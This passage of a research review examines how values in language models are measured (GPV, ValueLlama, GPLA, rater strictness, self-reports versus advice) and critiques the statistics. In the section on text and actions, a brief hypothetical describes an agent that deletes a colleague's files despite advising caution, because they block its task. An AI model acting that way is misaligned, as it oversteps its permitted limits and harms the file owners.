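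Suppose a model always shows the same mild bias, 0.3. It rates the policy of sorting without bias at 5 and the policy of trusting its intuition at 2. Its behaviour scores −0.3 under the first policy and +0.3 under the second, so the correlation between endorsement and behaviour is −1 even though the behaviour never changed. The models' behaviour in this task was almost identical in the two kinds of conversation (.98), which fits this explanation. Calculating the correlation separately for each policy would show whether any inversion remains.

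The surviving correlation for honesty should also be treated with caution, because the two policies in the honesty task, adjusting one's confidence and keeping it stable, are not simple opposites. Kocielnik and colleagues call their interpretation of this task provisional.

### From general principles to particular advice

Even a specific question may be too general if a model's advice depends on the details of a situation. ValueBench's requests for advice are general, such as whether to think before acting. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) instead places each item in several concrete situations.

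The researchers rewrote 155 items from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about the advice a model gives. For example, an item about putting oneself in another person's shoes became a recommendation that people do so when they are upset with someone. A language model then wrote situations in which a user must choose between following a recommendation and going against it. Three people checked each situation, leaving 2,262, and ten other people said which action they preferred in each.

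Twenty-five models gave advice in their own words, in at most two sentences, and had to recommend one of the two actions. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, identified the recommended action, and it agreed with the researchers on all 100 answers checked. In one situation, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked her savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, while Grok 4 told her to book.

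Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' advice with their self-reports, using only situations on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. Where nearly everyone agrees, a model may give the obvious advice regardless of its general tendency. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

This contrast is less striking than it sounds because the share of impulsive advice depends on how tempting the researchers made the impulsive option. A share of 50% therefore isn't equivalent to the midpoint of the questionnaire. People were also fairly evenly divided on the situations the researchers selected, so giving impulsive advice just above 50% of the time doesn't make a model reckless.

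The ranking of the models is better evidence because it doesn't require the two scales to match. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. Individual models also didn't consistently follow the statements they had endorsed most strongly. For some traits, stronger endorsement went with less supportive advice. The paper shows these patterns in charts but gives no correlation coefficients, so it's hard to tell how weak the relationship is.

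Questionnaires may predict models' advice poorly partly because the models are so similar. Even where people were evenly split, ten models from different families mostly recommended the same action, with average agreement above 83%. If models hardly differ in their advice, a questionnaire can do little to predict which model will give which advice. The results for individual models avoid this problem because they compare one statement with another, but they are no more encouraging.

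### Text and actions

In all of these studies, "behaviour" means text that a model writes. This is often reasonable for a chatbot, because instructions for making a weapon are dangerous as text, and bad advice can harm a user who follows it. A measure that predicted harmful answers would therefore be useful even if it predicted nothing else.

A model that works as an agent also runs programs, changes files or sends messages, and its actions may not match its advice. For example, it may tell a user to ask before deleting a colleague's files, then delete them itself when they block its task, because following its own advice might mean failing at the task.

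Of these four studies, only GPV's safety test uses value scores taken from free text, and it uses them to predict ratings of other text. The studies by Contreras and by Taubenfeld and colleagues compare self-reports with written answers. Kocielnik and colleagues come closest to testing actions, since turning over a card changes the outcome of a game, but the game exists only in the prompt. They acknowledge that their tasks don't cover extended work as an agent or the use of real tools. The four studies therefore provide no evidence that GPV's scores predict actions.

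To test whether GPV scores predict what a model does, a researcher could use GPV to score models' answers to ordinary questions, then give the same models tasks in an isolated computer system. Some tasks would put two values in conflict, such as finishing on time and respecting a file marked private. The system's log would record whether the model opened the file, so nobody would have to interpret the model's text. The researcher should also check whether the value scores predict better than simpler information, such as the model's general ability or its actions in earlier tasks.

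Such a study would need many more models than GPV's safety test had. It would need about 85 (own calculation) to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30 between a value score and an action, and more if many of the models came from the same few families.

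## How much of a score comes from the model that does the rating?

ValueLlama produces every GPV score by rating a short statement. If it consistently links certain values with each other, those links will appear in the scores of everyone it rates. Ye and colleagues count these learned links as an advantage, but a value circle in the results may then come from ValueLlama rather than from the subjects.

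### One remark, two values

Suppose a boss takes three employees white-water rafting and all three blog about it. Because the boss chose the trip, a remark about enjoying it is evidence of how much the employee values stimulation, but not of how much they value self-direction. The rater has learned that people who seek excitement tend to value independence, so it scores the remark for both. Each employee has also written about choosing a career against advice, which scores +.90 for self-direction. The figures in this example are invented.

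| Employee | View of the trip | Stimulation (trip) | Self-direction (trip) | Self-direction (career) | Self-direction (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed | Loved it | +.95 | +.80 | +.90 | +.85 |
| Flo | Thought it was all right | +.30 | +.20 | +.90 | +.55 |
| Gus | Hated it | −.90 | −.60 | +.90 | +.15 |

Across the three employees, stimulation and self-direction correlate almost perfectly. If the rater had treated the trip as irrelevant to self-direction, all three would have scored +.90 on that value and there would be no correlation. Since the two values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, a researcher would count the correlation as support for his theory.

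Scoring one remark for two values can also be correct. Dora's flight to Lisbon with no plan and no hotel arguably expresses both. But the theory also predicts, for example, that people who insist on independence at work will tend to look for excitement on holiday, and testing that requires separate remarks about work and holidays.

### Shuffling the remarks

A shuffling test would show how much of the circle comes from single perceptions that count towards several values. The researcher pools the perceptions from every blogger, keeping each perception's scores together, and reassigns them at random so that each blogger has as many as before. The new "bloggers" are random mixtures with no values of their own. The researcher recalculates the correlations between values and repeats the procedure, say a thousand times. If neighbouring values still correlate positively and opposite values negatively,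 that part of the circle can't come from differences between people.

With no real differences between bloggers, the expected correlation between two values is roughly

r = ρ × b / √(m × n),

where m and n are the numbers of perceptions scored for each value, b is the number scored for both, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores within those b perceptions (own derivation). The average blog in the GPV study has about 11 scored perceptions for self-direction and 13 for stimulation. If eight of them were the same and ρ were .5, the correlation would be .33 (own calculation). Longer blogs wouldn't reduce it, because m, n and b would all grow together.

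The shuffling test has to use ordinary correlations. The published map uses cosine similarity, and on it shuffled bloggers would probably look much the same as real ones, because shuffling hardly changes the average score for each value. The 17 language models all answered the same questions, so for them the researcher could swap whole answers between models, one question at a time.

Ye and colleagues don't report a test of this kind, and nobody else appears to have published one for GPV. They could run one using only the scores they already have.

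A circle that survived shuffling would count against GPV, but the rater could still be the source of one that weakened. Suppose Ed loves every thrill he writes about and Gus hates every one. If the rater treats a love of thrills as a sign of self-direction as well as stimulation, it will score Ed higher than Gus on both values. Shuffling will mix their remarks and weaken the correlation between the two values, even though the rater created it. To catch this, a researcher could write remarks that clearly involve one value and not its neighbour, like those about the boss's rafting trip, and see whether ValueLlama scores them for both.

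The rater probably doesn't produce the whole pattern. Among the 17 models, the published scores for tradition and hedonism correlate positively, and those for universalism and benevolence correlate negatively. A rater that imposed the circle on every text would be unlikely to produce either result.

Even if a rater's scores reproduced the value circle perfectly, that would show only that the scores are coherent. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) describes the same limit in economics. Alexander and Kling had six language models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at various levels of tax. Nobody knows the correct answer, so they checked whether the advice followed economic theory, which predicts, for instance, that support falls as the tax rises and that richer households accept higher taxes. The two newest models passed every theoretical test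 that could be scored. Yet for a household on $75,000, one model's estimates of what the policies were worth averaged about four times those from a survey of real people, and the other's about six times. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income. A rater could likewise reproduce the value circle by applying a rule about which values usually go together.

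### Do people who hold a value recognise it?

ValueLlama's scores depend partly on its training labels. *Value Portrait* objects that such labels record what annotators think someone with a given value would say, which may differ from what people who hold that value do say.

The paper tests this on two data sets not used to train ValueLlama, ValueNet, which crowdworkers labelled, and FULCRA, which a language model labelled. The researchers drew 20 items from each, asked 40 people per item whether they would say or do the same, and had them complete the PVQ. If a label is right, people who score high on that value should be more likely to identify with the item. Only one ValueNet item and two FULCRA items correlated clearly with the value on their label. One ValueNet item, about buying someone gifts from Amazon Prime, was labelled universalism, but people who valued universalism were less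 likely to identify with it.

*Value Portrait* attributes the mismatches to annotators' biases and stereotypes, but the test is too small to establish that. With 40 people, a true correlation of .30 would reach significance slightly less than half the time. By chance, about eight of 20 items would correlate significantly with at least one of ten unrelated values (own calculations), and the researchers found nine such items in one set and eleven in the other. Still, if every label had been right and every true correlation had been .30, about nine labels in each set should have matched, but only one or two did.

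A label can also be a fair description of a text and still fail this test. A rater would be correct to score "I'd help a friend in trouble" as support for benevolence, but nearly everyone would say this, so it hardly separates people who put benevolence first from everyone else.

*Value Portrait* addresses this problem by letting people who hold a value identify the responses that go with it. GPT-4o wrote 520 responses, five for each of 104 queries. About 46 of the 681 participants rated each response for how similar it was to their own thoughts, and all participants then completed the 21-item PVQ. A response was tagged with a value if its similarity ratings correlated with participants' scores for that value at more than .30 in either direction, with p below .05. Song and colleagues later used the tagged responses for their generation-probability profiles.

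This produced 549 of 5,200 possible links. With 46 people, about 4% of unrelated pairs would pass the same threshold, so up to about 220 of the links could be due to chance (own calculation). Song and colleagues' check on a fifth of the participants suggests that at least some of the rest are real.

Some of the links are surprising. One response advises a lonely person to contact family, old friends or colleagues. People who identified with it more tended to score higher on achievement (.49) and power (.37) and lower on benevolence (−.34), even though the advice sounds benevolent. Perhaps ambitious people think of loneliness as something to fix by reviving old contacts. The result may also be a sampling accident, since about three correlations of that size would arise by chance among 5,200 (own calculation).

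The links between responses and values follow the value circle. Two values that correlated with a response in the same direction were on average 1.59 steps apart on the circle, while two that correlated with it in opposite directions were 3.54 steps apart. Two values picked at random would be 2.78 steps apart on average (own calculation). No model scored these texts, so a model rater can't have created the pattern. But the pattern doesn't show that the circle can be recovered from text alone, because the participants' PVQ answers probably had that structure already, and anything that correlates with one value will then tend to correlate with its neighbours.

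The researchers had first asked GPT-4o for responses that expressed a particular value, but only 9 of 80 correlated with the intended value. For power, the model advised a lonely person to connect with "influential circles" and raise their social standing, which sounds more like a caricature than an ambitious person. The researchers still accept that language models can recognise values on the surface of existing text, which is the easier task and the one the rater performs in GPV.

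GPT-4o also exaggerates how much values differ between groups. It scored 0.58 points higher on tradition when playing a man than when playing a woman, whereas in the European Social Survey women score 0.11 higher than men. Its hedonism scores for left-wing and right-wing people differed by 0.74 points, compared with 0.03 in the survey. GPT-4o was playing roles in this experiment, not rating texts, but a rater with the same bias might score a remark higher on tradition if it were told that a man had written it.

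Replacing the rater can change the conclusion about a model's priorities. GPV ranks achievement first or second among Schwartz's ten values for 16 of its 17 models (own calculation). *Value Portrait* had 44 models rate its responses in the same way as the human participants, and most of the models scored low on achievement. The two studies differ in their models and tasks as well as their scoring, so the contrast doesn't show which is right, but it is too early to conclude that models value achievement.

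### Why use a model to rate text at all?

Human ratings cost far more. GPV scored 48,888 pairs of a perception and a value for the bloggers. At 20 seconds per pair, a person would need about 270 hours to judge them all once. Collecting 27 judgements per pair, as Demetriou and colleagues typically did for each song, would take about 7,300 hours and cost £66,000 at the £9 an hour that *Value Portrait* paid (own calculations).

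A model also applies the same standard to the first post and the last, whereas people get tired. The realistic alternative to ValueLlama is often a single research assistant rather than a large panel, and the ratings of song lyrics showed that one person's judgement is an unreliable guide to the values in a text.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) cites studies in which language models' overall marks for essays agreed moderately to highly with human marks, in some cases almost as well as human markers agree with one another. There is less evidence that models agree with trained people when rating values, because ValueLlama's published accuracy measures agreement with questionnaire keys, not with experts who scored the same blogs.

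Agreement on each value separately wouldn't prove that a model is measuring those values either. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) examines writing by second-language learners, which is marked both overall and for particular qualities. When GPT-4.1 gave only an overall mark, that mark correlated at .93 with the human marks for complexity. When it was asked to judge complexity itself, the correlation was lower, at .85. A model can thus appear to measure a particular quality when it is only tracking general quality. Similarly, a model that rates values could appear to measure each one when it is only tracking how positive a blogger sounds.

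### Strict and lenient raters

Two markers can put essays in the same order while one gives much lower marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 language models for this on 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, all 12 models' marks correlated similarly with human marks (.47 to .56), but the strictest model's average mark was 219 points lower than the most lenient's, on a 1,000-point scale. After allowing for differences in the spread of marks, the models varied in strictness 8 to 15 times as much as trained human markers did.

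Rasch models, a family of statistical models that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch began, separate a rater's strictness from the thing rated. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one to hate speech. Human annotators and nine language models had answered the same ten questions about online comments, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. For each question, the model compares the probability P(k) that a rater picks answer k with the probability of the next milder answer:

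log [P(k) / P(k−1)] = θ − δ − α − τ(k).

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme a comment must be for the question to apply, α is how strict the rater is about calling something hateful, and τ(k) is the additional threshold for answer k. If a rater with α = 0 has an even chance of choosing the stronger of two adjacent answers, a rater with α = 1 chooses it 27% of the time (own calculation).

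All nine language models called comments hateful more readily than the median human. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do so less readily (r = .52), which brought them closer to people. When Sachdeva and Boudol let each model's threshold vary by question, 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question differed significantly from the model's general level. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" too freely but did not readily say that a comment dehumanised anyone or called for violence or genocide.

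The equivalent in GPV would be a rater that is strict about power and lenient about stimulation. This wouldn't affect which blogger ranks highest on power, because the same rater scores everyone. But it would make nearly every blogger appear to care more about stimulation than about power, and GPV is supposed to measure such priorities.

Raters can agree closely even when the scale is faulty. Ratings from the nine language models agreed well on whether comments called for violence (.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the threshold for a stronger answer on that question was sometimes lower than the threshold for a milder one. A researcher could check in the same way whether "either" works as a middle point between "support" and "oppose" in GPV.

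Correcting for strictness takes fairly few human ratings. In Sunkavalli's study, 30 to 100 essays with human marks were enough to get most of the benefit of this correction. At one pass mark, the highest share of essays that a model wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10%. If each of Schwartz's ten values needed its own set of 30 to 100 ratings, GPV would need 300 to 1,000 human-rated perceptions (own calculation). Asking a model to mark the same essay several times made its marks more stable but no more accurate, so ValueLlama's perfectly repeatable scores are no substitute for this correction.

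Such a correction moves a rater's scores up or down but doesn't stop the rater from reading self-direction into a rafting trip. Markers have a similar problem called the halo effect, in which their general impression influences the marks they give for particular qualities. Sunkavalli found that asking a language model about each quality separately halved the halo effect. ValueLlama judges one value at a time, so any remaining links between values must come from the text or from what the model has learned.

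The human-rated perceptions could help tell these apart. For each perception, the researcher would subtract the human panel's score from ValueLlama's, once for stimulation and once for self-direction. If ValueLlama tends to overrate both values in the same perceptions, its scores link the two more closely than the panel's do. Different people should rate each value, because someone who rates both may also link them.

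### Languages, cultures and model families

Ye and colleagues tested GPV only in English, and the four students who checked its parser had similar backgrounds. The researchers hope that training ValueLlama partly on data checked by people from different cultures will reduce bias, but they don't test whether it does. Accurate translation wouldn't be enough to remove cultural bias, because ValueLlama isn't given the writer's country, which can affect what a remark reveals about the writer's values. For example, an unmarried blogger's remark that he lives with his parents reveals little about how much he values tradition if most unmarried adults in his country do the same, but it may reveal more if few do.

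Human ratings from one culture wouldn't solve this. The participants in *Value Portrait* answered in English and had limited ethnic diversity. The paper argues that this matters less for its method because it looks for consistency between a person's answers instead of collecting raw opinions. That seems too hopeful, since the link between a response and a value may also differ between cultures. For example, people who value tradition in different cultures may have very different views on whether a wife should do the cooking.

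A rater may also change its standard depending on whom a text is about. Sachdeva and Boudol found significant shifts in 82 of 126 combinations of language model and target group. All nine models labeled comments about Muslims hateful more readily than their general strictness would predict, while most did so less readily for comments about gay people. If ValueLlama shifts in similar ways, a remark about going to a mosque and one about going to church might get different scores for tradition. Swapping such words in otherwise identical perceptions would be an easy way to check this.

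The evidence on language is sparse. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking instructions, the models' ranking by strictness stayed nearly the same on Portuguese essays (rank correlation .89) but changed much more on English ones (.56). The two collections also differed in their essay questions and marking schemes, so language may not explain the difference. Because rewording can change the ranking, a rater checked with one set of instructions needs checking again when the wording changes.

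When the subjects are language models, the rater may be related to the subject. ValueLlama derives from Llama 3, and the 17 subjects included Llama 2. GPT-3.5 Turbo parsed the answers of all 17, including its own. Models trained on similar text may associate the same style of writing with good character, so a rater could mistake a familiar style for a sincere value. Contreras found that model judges agreed with models' self-descriptions of responsiveness more than people did, which is consistent with this. Ye and colleagues don't report whether GPV scores related models differently.

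Sachdeva and Boudol found large differences in strictness between models from the same developer, and in Sunkavalli's study, moving to a newer model from the same developer shifted marks by up to 133 points. Researchers can avoid this problem with ValueLlama by downloading it and keeping the same version. But the parser, GPT-3.5 Turbo, runs on OpenAI's servers, and the company can change or withdraw it. A researcher who replaced it would have to parse some old blogs again and compare the scores before treating new results as comparable.

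## Do language models need a list of values of their own?

Most of the scores discussed so far use lists of values that researchers drew up for people. Schwartz's ten values rest on human needs, and a chatbot has no body or family, so hedonism and tradition may be odd things to measure in it. The list also leaves out qualities that matter in a chatbot's work, such as accuracy. Several teams have therefore made lists for models. The most elaborate comes from the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach (GPLA) of Ye and colleagues.

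### Values as words

GPLA adapts the lexical hypothesis, an old idea from personality research. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes it as the idea that language encodes the differences between people that matter most socially. For example, if it's useful to know who is reliable, speakers will eventually have a word for reliability. Psychologists therefore collected adjectives, had people rate themselves and others on them, and looked for adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. This work led to the Big Five. Others later did the same with words for values, whereas Schwartz began with a theory and then tested it.

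The idea is harder to apply to language models. People needed the word "reliable" because they had to decide whom to trust. Models learned such words from people, so the vocabulary of a model's text may reflect differences that matter between people, not between models. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) cites a study that recovered factors corresponding to the Big Five from the probabilities a model assigns to trait adjectives. Models apparently learn much of the structure of human trait vocabulary along with the words.

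In *Beyond Human Norms* (2024), Biedma, Yi and colleagues made an early attempt at a list of values for models, called ValueLex. They asked more than 30 models to name their own values, varying settings such as temperature to obtain 525 "respondents". They grouped the 197 distinct value words in the answers by which words occurred together and by similarity of meaning, which gave three dimensions: competence (such as accuracy), character (such as kindness) and integrity (such as fairness). *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) adopted these three as "LLMs' Unique Value System".

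Biedma and colleagues also tested models that hadn't yet been trained as assistants. These produced 564 distinct words, and one model's list included family, money and faith. The words formed four dimensions much like Schwartz's four groups. This isn't surprising, since such models continue text as a person on the web might. The resemblance suggests that ValueLex's three dimensions describe the training of assistants more than language models in general.

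Ye and colleagues object that direct questions invite flattering answers, that changing the temperature hardly creates a new subject, and that two words in the same answer don't necessarily name related values. To test the last point, they matched ValueLex's words to Schwartz's values and found that the correlations mostly contradicted his circular arrangement of them. This is an odd test for them to use, because it assumes that models' values should follow the human pattern.

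### From model text to five factors

GPLA has five steps:

1. GPV's parser extracts perceptions from text that models have written. The text comes from ValueBench, the original GPV study and BeaverTails, a collection of answers about safety.
2. Kaleido names the values behind each perception. With ValueLex's words added, this gives 127,407 mentions of 1,183 distinct values.
3. A filter removes near-duplicates, which leaves 123 values.
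4. A language model writes one question for each of the 123 values. Every subject answers all the questions, and GPV scores all the answers on all the values.
5. Principal component analysis groups the values into factors.

The list is not fully independent of human lists. About 79% of the mentions (own calculation) come from ValueBench and GPV, whose questions were mostly designed to bring out values from human questionnaires.

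Principal component analysis starts with each subject's 123 scores. It finds the weighted sum of these scores that captures the most variation between subjects, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A value's loading shows how strongly it is associated with a component. On the second component, for example, adventure loads at .80 and safety at −.65, so subjects that favour adventure tend to oppose safety.

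The variation captured by each further component levelled off after the fifth or sixth. Ye and colleagues kept five components and dropped values that didn't fit clearly into one factor or made a factor less reliable. The counts and the last column below are this report's own calculations.

| Factor | Values kept | Examples | Cronbach's alpha | Average correlation between two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
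| Social Responsibility | 43 | Equity, empathy, teamwork | .96 | .34 |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | Challenge, boldness, adventure | .92 | .32 |
| Rule-Following | 15 | Realism, order, prudence | .84 | .26 |
| Self-Competence | 6 | Confidence, impact, achievement | .76 | .35 |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity, logic, neutrality | .72 | .39 |

All five alphas exceed the usual threshold of .7. The large differences between them mainly reflect the number of values in each factor. Rationality has the lowest alpha, although its values correlate most strongly on average.

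Some of these correlations may arise because the rater scored a single remark for several similar values, such as equity, equality and unity. When Ye and colleagues checked the list against 512 real conversations with chatbots, GPV found an average of 47.6 relevant values in each. That is more than a third of the list, which seems too many for a typical conversation, so the rater probably judges relevance too generously. Schwartz's ten values applied to 93% of the conversations, although the check was meant to show that they cover too little.

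### How new are the factors?

Ye and colleagues also scored the same subjects on Schwartz's values. The table shows the correlations with the five factors.

| Schwartz's value | Social Responsibility | Risk-Taking | Rule-Following | Self-Competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | .41 | .18 | −.15 | .11 | .47 |
| Benevolence | .65 | .09 | .09 | .11 | .12 |
| Conformity | −.12 | −.72 | .42 | −.13 | .17 |
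| Tradition | .19 | −.57 | .36 | −.06 | −.11 |
| Security | .32 | −.78 | .62 | −.06 | .21 |
| Power | −.35 | .16 | −.20 | .10 | −.10 |
| Achievement | .01 | .24 | .20 | .66 | .06 |
| Hedonism | −.30 | .49 | −.32 | .05 | −.27 |
| Stimulation | .04 | .58 | −.20 | .31 | −.10 |
| Self-direction | .05 | .60 | −.36 | .16 | .08 |

Risk-Taking is very close to one of Schwartz's two main oppositions, openness to change versus conservation. Social Responsibility resembles the other, self-transcendence versus self-enhancement, though it is not linked to achievement. Self-Competence is close to achievement, and Rule-Following combines security and conformity.

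Only Rationality has no close counterpart. Ye and colleagues see this as a difference between models and people, and note that models are often more rational. But a high level of rationality wouldn't create a separate factor, because factors come from differences between subjects. If every model were equally rational, there would be no Rationality factor.

How the team created its subjects helps to explain the resemblance to Schwartz. The 693 subjects are 33 models, each given 21 different prompts. One prompt only describes a helpful assistant, and another asks for concern about animal welfare. The other 19 are adapted from the Value Anchor prompts of Rozen and colleagues, one for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's later theory. So 627 of the 693 subjects were instructed to hold one of Schwartz's values (own calculation). An analysis of how such subjects differ will tend to find the differences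 that the prompts introduced.

The prompts also make the sample look larger than it is. Copies of one model share its knowledge and style, and different models may respond to a prompt in much the same way. A common formula for the effective number of subjects is

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where N is the total, m is the number of copies in each group, and ρ is the correlation between copies. With 21 copies of each model and a correlation of .3, the 693 subjects are worth about 99 independent ones (own calculation). The formula applies strictly to averages, so this is only a rough guide to the reliability of the factors. It also ignores the likeness between models under the same prompt, and between related models such as the seven from the Qwen1.5 series. Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their study of worldviews, where they describe their eight models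 as "not independent draws".

### Three comparisons with Schwartz

Ye and colleagues compared their system with Schwartz's in three ways. The first was confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a proposed grouping of values can reproduce the correlations in the data. The second was the safety test from the original GPV study, and the third used each system to train a model. Higher figures are better on every measure except RMSEA.

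| Measure | Schwartz's four groups | Schwartz's ten values | GPLA's five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit: CFI | .56 | .23 | .68 |
| Fit: RMSEA (lower is better) | .10 | .11 | .12 |
| Safety prediction | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 | 87% ± 9 |
| Training: harmlessness | – | −1.40 | −1.26 |
| Training: helpfulness | – | 2.13 | 2.16 |

The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far a grouping improves on the assumption that all the values are unrelated:

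CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀).

Here χ² measures the mismatch between the predicted and actual correlations, df adjusts for the complexity of the grouping, and the zeros mark the version that treats the values as unrelated. A perfect fit gives 1. Researchers usually require at least .90 or .95, and all three systems fall well below both thresholds.

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) uses no such baseline. With n subjects, it is

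RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (n − 1))].

A score up to about .06 is usually considered good, up to .08 acceptable, and above .10 poor. GPLA's system has the worst fit on this measure, although Ye and colleagues conclude that it fits the data better than Schwartz's system does.

Even GPLA's lead on CFI comes from an uneven comparison. The team apparently tested its own system only on the 92 values it had kept, but tested Schwartz's four groups on all 123, including the 31 it had dropped. The paper also reports AIC and BIC, two statistics that penalise a model for every quantity it has to estimate. If both tests used 693 rows of data, the gap between AIC and BIC implies 194 estimated quantities for GPLA's system and 252 for Schwartz's groups. These are exactly the numbers needed for five factors with 92 values and four factors with 123 (own calculations).

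Ye and colleagues set aside half of the data to test their system, which is good practice. But unless they set aside whole models and prompts, the same ones appear in both halves. Half of the 693 subjects also gave them fewer than the five per value they wanted, so they resampled the data, which repeats existing subjects and adds no new information.

The team's method of assigning values to Schwartz's groups also put his system at a disadvantage. A program matched each value to the Schwartz value with the most similar wording, so it had to place even values such as logic and punctuality, which have no obvious place in his theory. Similar wording is also a poor guide to psychological similarity. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) grouped 2,818 trait adjectives by a language model's measure of their meaning, and found that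 basic features of the words shaped the groups more than psychological concepts did. GPLA's own groups, by contrast, came from the subjects' scores. Schwartz's theory would get a fairer test if psychologists sorted the 123 values and could leave some out.

On safety, GPLA leads Schwartz's four groups by about a third of a pair out of six (own calculation), which is well within the spread of the results. Hofstede's dimensions had already done almost as well in the original study, although they were made for comparing countries.

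For the training comparison, the team rewarded a model for answers whose value scores were close to a target. They derived the targets from about 16,000 pairs of answers, one of which people had preferred. For each value, the target is the number x that minimises

Σ (|x − preferred| − |x − rejected|),

where "preferred" and "rejected" are the scores of the two answers. For GPLA's system, this gave −1 for Risk-Taking and +1 for the other four factors.

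The model trained on these targets was slightly more harmless and helpful than the one trained on Schwartz's values, but the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs. An earlier version of the procedure, also based on Schwartz's values, scored −1.52 for harmlessness, so changing the rater and some settings improved the score by .12, nearly as much as the .14 gained by changing the list of values. The target for Self-Competence also conflicts with the safety test, where the factor had a weight of −.89, so it counted against a model's safety.

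### What other lists for models contain

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) built a list of values from real use. A team at the AI company Anthropic took 700,000 conversations with its Claude models from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than facts. The team then used Claude to name the values expressed in Claude's responses. This produced 3,307 values, which the team sorted into five broad groups. Over half of all mentions were practical or epistemic, meaning they concerned getting things done or handling knowledge well. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9%.

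Huang and colleagues found that few of the human frameworks they examined include values such as logical coherence, and they suggest that AI systems may need frameworks of their own. But their list has an equivalent for every value in Schwartz's, which supports adding to human frameworks more than replacing them.

Ye and colleagues also define a value much more broadly than Schwartz does, including any consideration that seems to influence a response and concerns what ought to be done. Clarity and thoroughness would appear just as often in a good tax adviser's letters, but that wouldn't justify a separate value system for tax advisers. To test whether such values are specific to models or come from the job of giving advice, researchers could have people answer GPLA's 123 questions as advisers and analyse the answers in the same way. If Rationality emerged as a factor among people too, it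 wouldn't be specific to models. Ye and colleagues don't report such a test.

Another approach starts from what developers want. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) condensed the principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI into 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care. They then ranked each model's values by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Privacy came first or second for all the leading models, but care was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 and tenth for GPT-4.1. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses the same 16 values. Such a list is well suited to checking whether models follow their developers' principles, but it may miss values the developers never thought of.

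*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) also avoids Schwartz's list, on the grounds that such frameworks exist mainly to analyse people. It uses everyday values such as clarity and honesty, which it describes as easier to train into a model. Each of these lists suits its own purpose, but a model's score for integrity in ValueLex can't be compared directly with its rank for truthfulness among the 16 values.

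### What a shared list makes possible

A list that covers both people and models lets researchers measure how the two differ, which a list made only for models would not. Zhang and colleagues used survey answers from about 95,000 people to calculate how far the profiles of 106 models were from those of whole countries. The two most different countries were .484 apart, and most models were farther than that from even the most similar country. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in the average profile, and the rest from differences in spread.

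The two surveys in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' study also show the advantage of having human results for comparison. They had 5,171 adults' answers to the first survey, so they could report that models rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than people did, and that Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on three of these scales before its training as an assistant and below it afterwards. No human results exist for the second survey, so they could only report where the models' answers agreed. Zheng and colleagues could likewise show how little models resembled the human viewpoints in the Q-sort study only because people had sorted the same statements.

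But a shared list is misleading if its values work differently in models. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to Schwartz's values. Values from the same higher-order group had similar directions, as the theory suggests, but so did security and self-direction, which conflict in people. If they don't conflict in a model, its security score means something different from a person's. But similar directions are only indirect evidence that the two don't conflict, since values can be related in meaning and still conflict in practice.

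GPLA's research group has continued to use lists of values developed for people. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) used 28 value systems from psychological questionnaires to study models working as agents. They gave 14 models tasks in simulated software environments, each designed so that two values would favour different actions, and a language model judged what the agents did. Among Schwartz's values, security ranked in the top three for ten of the models, while benevolence was generally near the bottom. In the original GPV study, every model had scored high on benevolence in its written answers. The studies used different models, tasks and scoring, so the contrast doesn't prove that models act less kindly than they write, but it was noticeable only because the studies shared a list of values.

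Researchers can combine the two kinds of list, because GPV accepts any value by name. They could keep Schwartz's ten, add a few such as accuracy or objectivity, and score both people and models on all of them. An added value would be worth keeping if it predicted something that the ten do not, such as how often a model admits that it doesn't know an answer. GPLA's Rationality is the most promising candidate, because it overlaps least with Schwartz's values.
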